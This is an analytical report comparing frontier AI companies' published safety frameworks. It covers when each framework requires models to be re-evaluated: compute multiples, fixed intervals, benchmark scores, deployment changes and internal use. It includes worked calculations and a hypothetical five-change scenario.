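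Compute doesn't capture gains from new tools or light fine-tuning, but the three-month interval limited how long such gains could go untested. The interval would have triggered most of the tests, since compute would have to grow 1,296 times (6^4) in a year to increase sixfold every quarter. The sixfold rule would matter mainly when Naver finished a much larger model between two quarterly tests.

The rule was also limited to loss of control, which Naver defined as AI causing the severe disempowerment of humanity. For misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, Naver promised safeguards before deployment and monitoring afterwards, but set no interval. It didn't say whether its own HyperCLOVA X models counted as frontier models or only as hyperscale ones, which the quarterly tests didn't cover.

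Naver called quarterly evaluation "our goal" but wrote that systems "will be assessed" sooner if there is a sixfold rise. In its announcement of the framework, Naver omitted the word "goal" and said it assessed frontier systems every three months.

### From models to services

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, applies to services rather than models. Naver now builds products such as its AI Shopping Agent by combining several models, some from other companies, and argues that checking each model separately would miss risks that come from the combination. Naver calls the 2024 text a "Beta".

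Naver's main trigger for a new risk evaluation is now the launch of a service. Naver sorts services by how they are used and how much harm they could do. If a service falls in an area that South Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, and could seriously affect people, Naver carries out an impact assessment before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards. For other services, the classification requires only suitable safety measures. Elsewhere in the document, Naver promises "ongoing safety evaluations" after launch for its AI services in general, but doesn't say how often.

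Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver had already used its new review process on AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June, from design to launch. This is evidence that Naver reviewed the service before release, but not that it repeated any tests.

Naver is right about combined models, and a service-level review may catch problems that a benchmark can't. But Naver no longer has a rule for a model that becomes more capable inside an existing service. It doesn't promise a new assessment when it replaces one model with another or when a service reaches more people, although it acknowledges that wider use may change the impact. It also no longer mentions loss of control, the only risk that had a fixed assessment interval in 2024.

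### Magic's coding score

Magic's trigger is a score on a public benchmark. The rule in its *AGI Readiness Policy*, as quoted by METR, applies when a model exceeds 50 percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run. LiveCodeBench is a regularly updated collection of programming problems.

Crossing 50 percent commits Magic to adding "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations" and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it to the public. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic "will halt further model development" until they are. Crossing 50 percent doesn't directly trigger tests, but a separate rule requires Magic to test for dangerous capabilities before publicly deploying a model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance.

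If Magic's model scored 55 percent while rivals scored 80, Magic would need to have a testing system, but the rule on frontier models wouldn't require Magic to use it. The new system might close this gap by setting its own triggers.

This design makes sense for a small company whose models are still well behind the frontier. Magic can put off expensive tests until they are likely to matter, and a numerical threshold makes it hard for the company to argue that the tests aren't due yet. Coding ability is also a reasonable early sign that a model can hack or automate AI research, two of the four dangers in Magic's policy. It is a much weaker sign of a third, that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

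The score can trigger the commitment only once, when a model passes 50 percent, so a later rise to 70 or 90 percent has no effect under this rule. Because the problems change, 50 percent may be harder to reach on one edition of the benchmark than on another. The clauses that METR quotes set no interval for repeating the dangerous-capability tests.

### G42's comparison with other companies' models

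G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025. It promises evaluations "throughout the model lifecycle" and, like Microsoft, uses less intensive tests to decide which models need thorough ones. The rule, which METR also quotes, is unusual because it compares G42's model with another company's model that has already been thoroughly evaluated.

G42 first runs public and in-house benchmarks related to a particular danger. Suppose a full evaluation has found a rival's model "definitively below" the capability threshold, and that model scores 60 percent on a public biology benchmark. If G42's model scores 55 percent, G42 presumes that its model is also below the threshold. If it scores 65 percent, G42 can't presume this and will run in-depth tests unless its preliminary results rule out dangerous ability in some other way.

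G42 compares its models only with ones that have tested below the threshold, so its baseline, unlike Microsoft's from 2025, doesn't become easier to pass as the frontier advances.

But the presumption lets a G42 model inherit its rating from another company's model, and G42 may know little about how well that company tested it. Two models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in how well they use tools or carry out long tasks. G42 builds models for Arabic and Hindi speakers but says only that it "may" test them in those languages, so an English benchmark could underestimate their capabilities.

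G42 doesn't list any updates that require a new evaluation. On its website, G42 makes its governance board responsible for "regular evaluations of AI models" and promises annual transparency reports. Neither commitment specifies how often G42 tests a model. The website's six- and twelve-month timetable is for introducing the framework, not for repeating tests.

### Cohere's check for regressions

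"When a model is nearing launch", Cohere carries out its main evaluation, a comprehensive final assessment of performance and safety (Cohere, 2025). Its chief scientist has the final say on whether the model is ready.

METR found no rule on the timing of evaluations in Cohere's framework. The framework does make release a trigger for evaluation, so METR's finding is too strong if that counts as a timing rule. The finding is fair for severe risks, because Cohere's evaluation mostly covers other harms. Cohere concentrates on harms it can observe today, such as discriminatory answers, insecure code and child sexual abuse material. It considers the research on AI and biological weapons too immature, partly because existing studies don't properly compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

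Cohere does specify a baseline. It considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions it launched before. This rule can detect that a model has become worse at refusing harmful requests, but it isn't designed to detect that a model has become better at something dangerous.

Small losses could also add up. If each of five new versions performed 2 percent worse than the last on a safety test, and Cohere considered each loss insignificant, the fifth would be almost 10 percent below the starting point:

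1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

Cohere could prevent this by comparing each model with several earlier versions, and its wording allows for that.

The document does describe repeat testing. Cohere's testers attack its models during development and "post-launch", though the document gives no schedule. In one exercise, they reworded the safety instructions to see whether a model would still follow them. Cohere turned the results into a standard test and ran it on later versions.

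Many customers run Cohere's models on their own computers, where the company can't see how people use them. Cohere expects those customers to do their own monitoring and offers to help with additional tests.

### NVIDIA's risk scores

NVIDIA uses a risk score to decide how thoroughly to assess a product, and a list of changes to decide when to reassess it. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) sets out the current version of this process, which applies from August 2025.

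A preliminary assessment during the design phase rates a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the overall score. A shop's stock-monitoring system might score 1, while a model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5. A score of 4 or 5 requires a detailed assessment, and a score of 5 also requires an independent committee's approval.

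In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each possible hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency counts for up to 4 points and each of the other factors for up to 2, so the worst hazard scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. Hazards that are harder to detect or predict get more points. In one example, a disinformation hazard's score falls from 49 to 5 once engineers add filters, limits on use and watermarks.

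NVIDIA repeats its assessments if "pre-defined thresholds are met". It gives four examples: a "significantly modified" component, new operating conditions, maturing technology, and a hazard that turns out to be severe or frequent. If the new assessment raises the model's overall score, NVIDIA should apply the stricter approval rules before it releases the latest version. This list of examples is at least as clear as xAI's trigger points, and NVIDIA doesn't weaken it with "may", although METR counted NVIDIA among the companies with no rule on when to evaluate.

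NVIDIA's list gives no figures for its thresholds and doesn't define "significantly". A repeated risk assessment also needn't include new capability tests. A general-purpose model already at 5 can't score higher even if its hacking skills improve, so the rule about rising scores is useless for the models that matter most here.

Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had no frontier models under development, but that may have changed. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition with Mistral AI and seven other companies to build open "frontier-level" models. NVIDIA's framework defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, so a model that only matched them would not count. Such a model would probably still score 5 because of its broad capabilities.

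### Signatories without a framework

MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA and Magic signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025, along with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the number of signatories to twenty. By METR's count, twelve had published a framework.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list consulted in December 2026, names six that had not:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, from China
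- Inflection AI, from the United States
- Mistral AI, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates

METR's list still uses the title that Meta dropped for its framework in April 2026, so some of the six companies may have published a framework since METR last checked. If none has, those that signed in May 2024 are almost two years past their deadline, and no Chinese signatory has published a framework.

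The two remaining signatories are harder to classify. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, but METR doesn't consider the summary a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. In March 2025, METR described both documents as similar responses to the Seoul commitments, but left them out of its twelve. Six signatories therefore have no framework for severe risks, or eight if IBM and Samsung are included.

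These companies may still evaluate their models thoroughly without publishing a rule about it, and the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models in Europe to assess systemic risks. But outsiders have no published trigger they could use to tell whether a test is overdue. Even when a company has a framework, a promise of "ongoing" evaluation isn't evidence that an evaluation took place.

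### The five companies compared

Naver's 2024 rule was more specific about timing than any current rule at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or xAI. Of the rules still in place, Magic's 50 percent trigger is as precise as Meta's 75 percent trigger for harder hacking tests, and G42's baseline is clearer than Microsoft's current one. Cohere and Naver test around a launch but do not specify any change to a released model that would require a new test. None of the five currently has a published rule that requires testing at fixed intervals.

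| Company | Version | Trigger event | Interval | Force of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver (replaced) | June 2024 | Sixfold rise in performance | Three months | "Our goal" for the interval, "will" for the sixfold rise |
| Naver | July 2026 | Launch of a high-risk service | None; "ongoing" after launch | Stated as practice: "we conduct" |
| Magic | Published by March 2025 | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench; public release of a model beyond the coding frontier | None in the clauses METR quotes | "Will" |
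| G42 | February 2025 | Preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous ability | None; "throughout the model lifecycle" | "Will" |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Model "nearing launch" | None | Stated as practice: "conducts" |
| NVIDIA | August 2025 | Significant modification, new operating conditions, maturing technology, or a severe or frequent hazard | None; reviews "periodically" | Stated as practice: "repeated if" |

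## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: how their triggers differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three safety frameworks. Early versions required a new evaluation after a fixed rise in effective compute, a rule that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI don't have today. All three companies have since dropped it. Anthropic now publishes risk reports on a schedule, OpenAI lists the kinds of deployment that need an evaluation, and Google DeepMind runs a light check when it finishes a round of post-training.

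### The fixed multiples they started with

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) promised evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In May 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By February 2025 Google had replaced those figures with a statement that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly" (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed tests, but it kept its fourfold rule the longest, until February 2026.

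The last version of the fourfold rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Suppose Anthropic had fully assessed a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Four months later it trains a successor with 10^26 operations, using better methods that need only 40 percent as much compute for the same performance. The increase in effective compute is:

(10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^25)) × (1 ÷ 0.4) = 2 × 2.5 = 5

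The successor needs a full assessment, although its raw compute only doubled. If the better methods had saved a third of the compute, the increase would have been threefold (2 × 1.5), and Anthropic could have waited until six months of improvements had accumulated.

The pace of progress determines whether the compute multiple or the time limit applies first. In its current policy, Anthropic uses ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an illustration. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months (ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years), so Anthropic's six-month limit would have applied first. OpenAI's doubling would have taken just under four months. Google's sixfold increase would have taken almost ten months, well past its three-month limit. If progress were twice as fast, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and Anthropic's multiple would apply before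 its six-month limit.

### Anthropic: a risk report every three to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main recurring requirement is that Anthropic write a Risk Report describing how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases new models.

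Each report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly released by a cut-off date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers unreleased models that could sabotage important work or automate research, if Anthropic determines that their risk significantly exceeds that of the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

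Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic's policy no longer uses the term "notably more capable". Under version 2.2, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to check whether a model met that description. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in the risk areas corresponded to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the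 executive in charge of the policy, ordered a full assessment.

Anthropic doesn't give a multiple, benchmark or procedure for deciding what counts as "significantly more capable", so an outsider can't predict whether a particular improvement will qualify. The fixed interval is much easier to check, because a delay can be measured in days. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after the old three-month deadline.

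The baseline offers some protection against many small updates. It stays at the models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, so unanalysed improvements add up. But an analysis in a system card is enough to move the baseline forward, and Anthropic sets no minimum depth for that analysis.

Like Meta's list of events, these rules govern publication. A Risk Report has to include evaluation results for each model it covers, but Anthropic doesn't promise to rerun the tests on a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic can also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The current policy no longer includes the preliminary assessment, so this is the closest it comes to letting a shorter check replace a full assessment.

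The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. There is no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI all include as a risk area. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks. Because the two documents are separate, California can hold Anthropic to the framework, but probably not to the three-to-six-month interval in the voluntary policy.

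The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, and the officer settles questions about what the policy means. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, which should reveal a missed deadline. An outside review of a report's reasoning is required in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls that level of capability a very high bar. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, asks for a review.

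Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models and another on how the company reviews models before using them internally. The next report is due between November 2026 and February 2027.

### OpenAI: deployments that could cross a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (15 April 2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, though it may have revised the text since.

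The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the risks. A safeguards report explains why OpenAI considers its protections sufficient. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that need an evaluation:

- **New frontier models:** every one that OpenAI plans to release outside the company.
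- **Agents:** any system that can act on its own and substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use.
- **Changed deployment conditions:** a significant change, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable.
- **Incremental updates and distilled models:** those with unexpectedly large gains in capability. (A distilled model is a smaller one trained on the output of a larger one.)

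Under the rule on agents, OpenAI may have to evaluate a product even if its model has already passed. The rule on deployment conditions covers changes in who controls the model. For example, a safeguards report written for ChatGPT would no longer apply if OpenAI published the model's weights.

Incremental updates are the weak point in OpenAI's rules. An ordinary update falls outside OpenAI's examples unless its gains are unexpectedly large, and OpenAI has to measure the gains to discover that. Amazon's rule is slightly better here because it requires a test if an update *could* meaningfully improve the model. OpenAI's general rule also covers potential gains, but only if there is a "plausible chance" that the update would bring the model to a new threshold. A large improvement that still leaves the model clearly below the threshold may not require a test.

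OpenAI's evaluations have two levels. "Scalable" evaluations are automated tests that it can run often, and "deep dives" use slower methods, such as expert testers or laboratory studies, to check what the automated tests found. OpenAI introduced this division because it was releasing models more frequently. If the automated tests indicate that a model hasn't reached a threshold, OpenAI can skip the deep dive. It promises "periodic" deep dives to validate the automated tests but doesn't say how often it will do them.

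OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides on those recommendations, and a board committee oversees its decisions. The advisory group presumably also decides whether an update qualifies for evaluation.

OpenAI does test models before they are ready for release. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations. Early testing is essential at this level because the framework requires safeguards against critical capabilities during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

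### OpenAI's separate document for California and Europe

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach. The new framework serves as OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it must have under the European Code of Practice. It covers models that meet the legal definitions, including their compute thresholds, whereas the Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold.

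The document has OpenAI decide every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models sold in Europe, but it sets no interval for the updates themselves. OpenAI adopts the Code's three exceptions but words one of them more broadly. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, while the Code also requires the model's tendencies and means of action to be unchanged. If OpenAI connected a model to a payment system without altering its weights, the model would have a new means of action but arguably the same capabilities, so OpenAI's wording could excuse an update that the Code requires. OpenAI agreed to follow the Code's version, so the difference should matter more to readers of the framework than to European regulators.

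OpenAI also promises to complete a new risk assessment and update the report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

OpenAI's wording on lighter tests is as weak as xAI's. OpenAI "may from time to time" run them at trigger points, which "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe the risks have materially changed. xAI's framework, adopted a month later, uses nearly the same phrases, possibly because both companies drew on the Code. But xAI lists serious incidents and riskier integrations among the triggers for optional tests, while OpenAI treats them as possible grounds for a full assessment of models under the European rules.

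### Google DeepMind: a check after post-training

Of the three companies, Google has published the most complete procedure for updated models, in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026). That version was still the newest on Google DeepMind's site in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers. Google defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models, so a Google model can qualify even if rivals are well ahead. Google counts versions that get their basic abilities mainly from the same original training run as one model.

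For later versions, Google proceeds in steps:

1. When a round of post-training ends, Google checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It considers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks.
2. If the version has improved, Google considers whether the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. It "may" run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests to find out.
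3. If the answer to both questions is yes, Google carries out another full assessment before releasing the version.

Google DeepMind compares a model's performance with that of the last version that had a full assessment, so small improvements count together even if none is material by itself. Meta also measures change cumulatively, but it tracks training compute and would miss gains from better methods.

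The second step is less reliable. Suppose post-training raises a model's score on a general science benchmark from 60 to 75 percent. Google could accept that the improvement is material, decide that it doesn't affect the case on biological weapons, and release the model without testing its biological skills. The short tests that could confirm this judgement are optional. Google also starts the procedure only after post-training, so connecting an existing model to new tools doesn't clearly require a check. Google reduces this gap by testing models with the tools and extra computing power that it expects people to use with them.

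Google's dangerous-capability tests are called early-warning evaluations because they are meant to detect a danger before it arrives. Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google examines how close it is and prepares a response, usually involving safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

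The longer the time between assessments, the further below the critical level the alert threshold should be. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 points on some test and Google's models gain five points a month. The alert threshold could be no higher than 80 − 3 × 5 = 65 with assessments every three months, and no higher than 40 with assessments every eight months. Google's first framework gave an interval that could be used for this calculation, but the current one doesn't. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the margin too small.

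Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One applies when Google can't rule out that a model without safeguards would seriously undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google says it "will" periodically reassess the risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses, but again doesn't say how often.

Google assigns release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, and doesn't specify who decides whether an improvement is material. In its analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the tracked levels but found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

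The framework doesn't mention a separate version for California or Europe, but it uses the Code's language about undermining the case for acceptable risk. Google also reports on individual models. For example, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

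### The seven companies compared

This table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and leaves out its legal document. It concentrates on what happens after a model's first release.

| Company | Event or interval | Comparison baseline | Depth | Force of the wording | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Report every 3–6 months; significantly more capable or riskier model | All models with publicly analysed risks | Full report, or a separate analysis of one model | "Will" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve reports |
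| OpenAI | New agents, changed deployment conditions, unexpectedly capable updates | Existing capability and safeguards reports | Automated tests, then deep dives | Firm for deployments in scope | Presumably the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | End of a post-training round | Last fully assessed version | Light check, then full assessment | Firm for the first check, "may" for short danger tests | Not specified |
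| Microsoft | Screening every six months; deeper test after material changes | None specified | General benchmarks, then dangerous capabilities | Firm for the interval | Not specified |
| Amazon | Major update that could improve capabilities | None specified | Unclear for updates | "Will" | Not specified |
| Meta | Significant updates, new tools or scaffolding, wider release, major incidents | Compute of the last version with a report | Updated or new report | Firm but qualified by "as appropriate" | Probably the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
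| xAI | Yearly assessment; four optional occasions | None specified | Full assessment yearly, smaller tests otherwise | Firm for the year, "may" for the rest | Not specified |

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used fixed multiples as triggers, their rules were more specific than those of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but this is now only partly true.

Microsoft has the most specific testing interval, since it screens models every six months even if they haven't changed. Anthropic's reports can be more frequent and contain much more evidence, but they don't have to include new tests of old models. OpenAI can decide to do nothing at the end of its European interval, and Google has no interval. Microsoft's advantage is limited because its screening uses only general benchmarks, and its rule for deeper tests is no more precise than "significantly more capable".

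Meta's list of events is about as specific as OpenAI's. Both include new tools or features and the publication of weights, and Meta adds major incidents. OpenAI's list affects testing more because it determines which deployments need an evaluation, while Meta's determines which need a report. But of the seven companies' frameworks, only Meta's gives a numerical test score that triggers further testing (75 percent on simple hacking challenges). OpenAI says it sets such levels for its automated tests in advance, and Google has alert thresholds, but neither framework gives the figures.

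The assumption is more accurate for Amazon and xAI. Amazon names one triggering event but doesn't define it, and sets no baseline. Between yearly assessments, xAI commits only to an evaluation before public release, which may not cover updates. Google's procedure covers more of these points than either company's.

### Models that stay inside the company

The three leading developers also go further than Amazon, where internal use doesn't trigger an evaluation. Meta promises to assess its staff's use of frontier models "regularly", but doesn't specify an interval. Rules on internal use matter more now that companies are holding back some of their strongest models. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

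During such a pause, a trigger tied to public release has no effect on the newest models. OpenAI's framework would still cover a significant internal agent. Google requires approval for sensitive internal uses once a model has reached one of its levels for automated research or loss of control, but the only fixed event before which it requires a full assessment is external release. Anthropic would still have to produce its periodic report and, for a significantly riskier internal model, a separate analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model is significantly riskier, not when its staff start using it, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

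## How five changes to one model fare under each framework

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. It treats the model as a frontier model, gives it a full risk assessment and finds that it needs no special safeguards. It then sells access in Europe and elsewhere through an API, a connection that lets customers' software send prompts to the model. Customers can't fine-tune the model or download its weights. Five things then happen:

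1. The company pre-trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations.
2. It trains the original model further in two rounds of 1.5 × 10^25 operations each, and releases an updated version after each round.
3. It gives the original model new scaffolding for working as an agent, plus tools for running code, without changing the weights.
4. It publishes the weights.
5. Nine months pass, and outsiders find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

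The table treats each change separately and shows whether it requires a new evaluation or a new published risk analysis. "Depends" means the answer depends on a term the company hasn't clearly defined. Scheduled reviews count only in the last column, because they would happen even without the other four changes.

| Company | 1. New pre-training | 2. Further training | 3. Scaffolding and tools | 4. Published weights | 5. Nine months |
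|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Required | Depends | Depends | Required | Required (screening) |
| Amazon | Required | Depends | Depends | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Required | Depends | Depends | Required | Depends |
| xAI | Required | Depends | Optional | Depends | Optional |
| Anthropic | Depends | Depends | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required (report) |
| OpenAI | Required | Depends | Depends | Required | Optional |
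| Google DeepMind | Required | Required (light check) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Optional |

The frameworks differ most over published weights and the passage of time. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI require a new evaluation when they publish weights, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google have no rule for it. Only Microsoft and Anthropic have to do anything within the nine months. The frameworks differ little over new pre-training and further training. Six of the seven companies require an evaluation after new pre-training, and for six of the seven, whether further training requires one depends on an undefined term. None clearly requires a new evaluation for scaffolding and tools.

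The OpenAI row may soon be out of date. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still applied the existing one.

The table also leaves out the law. The European Code of Practice lists further post-training, more tools and better evaluation methods among the possible grounds for a full reassessment. Amazon and xAI therefore have firmer duties in Europe than the table shows, although the Code's rule also depends on whether a change has "materially undermined" the earlier case for accepting the risks.

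### A successor with over three times the compute

The successor uses about 3.3 times as much compute as the original, so no company could easily call it a minor update. But the frameworks require very different amounts of evaluation. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* calls for both a maximal capability evaluation and a safeguards evaluation before deployment. Microsoft would screen the successor at four stages, but would run the deeper assessment only if the model showed "frontier capabilities". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) requires evaluation before public release but doesn't specify how thorough it must be.

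Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the exception because it requires a separate risk analysis for a release only if the company determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The successor would probably meet this condition if the original were Anthropic's most capable model, but it might not if Anthropic had already published an analysis of a more capable one.

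In that case, the successor would not be covered until the next Risk Report. That could take more than six months, because a report only has to cover models that were public on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could be left out until the following report, about seven months after its release.

California law closes most of this gap. The successor took more than 10^26 operations to train, so SB 53 would require a large developer to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the time it deployed the model. The law wouldn't apply to the original model, which is below that threshold.

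### Two rounds that are small separately

Microsoft screens a model after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the base model's compute. For this model, a third is 2 × 10^25 operations. The two rounds compare with the original as follows:

One round: (1.5 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 10^25) = 25%

Both rounds: (3 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 10^25) = 50%

Each round is below Microsoft's limit, and the two together are above it. If Microsoft treated the result of the first round as the new base model, the second would count for even less:

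(1.5 × 10^25) ÷ (7.5 × 10^25) = 20%

Microsoft's rules might instead require a screening for each updated version, however little compute went into it. Microsoft also screens every model covered by the frontier AI laws after post-training and before deployment, and the original model is above the European threshold. On this reading, the one-third rule would matter mainly for models that the laws don't cover. The reading is sensible, but Microsoft doesn't say whether an update to a released model starts the sequence again.

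Meta's compute threshold doesn't settle the matter either:

6 × 10^25 + 2 × (1.5 × 10^25) = 9 × 10^25

The total is just under the 10^26 operations at which Meta counts any model as Frontier AI. A third round of the same size would bring it to 1.05 × 10^26. Until then, Meta's framework covers the updated model only if its capabilities qualify it, for example if it is reasonably likely to be better at hacking than Meta's existing models. Meta would also need to decide whether a 25 or 50 percent increase over the last version with a preparedness report is "substantial".

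OpenAI has a presumption that resembles Meta's inherited rating. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in a footnote that a fine-tuned, distilled or compressed version of a model below the "high" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that the model's capability has increased significantly. The presumption would apply here because the original model needed no special safeguards. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. Microsoft and Amazon do not say who makes the equivalent decision.

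Amazon would have to decide whether either round is a "major" update. xAI calls evaluation a precondition for public release but also says tests are optional when it releases an updated model, so whether it would require a new evaluation depends on which statement takes priority.

Google is the only company that clearly has to act after each round, with a light check that compares the new version to the last one that had a full assessment. If each round raised a benchmark score by four points, Google would consider an eight-point gain after the second. Google still decides whether eight points is "material", so a full assessment is not certain.

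The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that updated frameworks, including those of Meta, xAI and the three leading developers, sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Both problems affect this case. But a numerical threshold wouldn't necessarily catch the two rounds. They increase raw compute 1.5-fold, so the rules that the leading developers have since dropped would have applied only if training methods had improved as well:

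| Old trigger in effective compute | Improvement in methods needed for the two rounds | Improvement needed for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: more than twofold | More than 1.33-fold | None |
| Anthropic: fourfold | 2.67-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Google DeepMind: sixfold | 4-fold | 1.8-fold |

### New tools, same weights

A model can score much higher without retraining. Meta's Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of the Cybench hacking challenges with one attempt at each and 79.0 percent with ten. The extra attempts, which scaffolding can supply automatically, raised the score past the 75 percent at which Meta requires harder tests. Meta's rule accounts for this by using the ten-attempt score.

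xAI's Grok 4 did better at virology on the web than through the API, by 11 percentage points, but slightly worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The effect of a new set-up therefore varies by task, and xAI didn't isolate what caused the differences.

There is a reasonable case for not retesting every time a company adds a tool, because a good first assessment should already have included tools. OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolding available. Meta tests a model with the scaffolding and tools available for the planned deployment. It also adds tools when it tests the cyber skills of a model that it will sell through an API. If the company in this example had tested its model with a similar agent set-up before launch, it might learn little from retesting after the third change.

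Testers can use only the scaffolding that exists at the time. Later scaffolding may be much better, or connect the model to something nobody had planned for. This is especially relevant to OpenAI's definition of "critical" cyber capability, which a model could meet because of its tools. One way to reach that level is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

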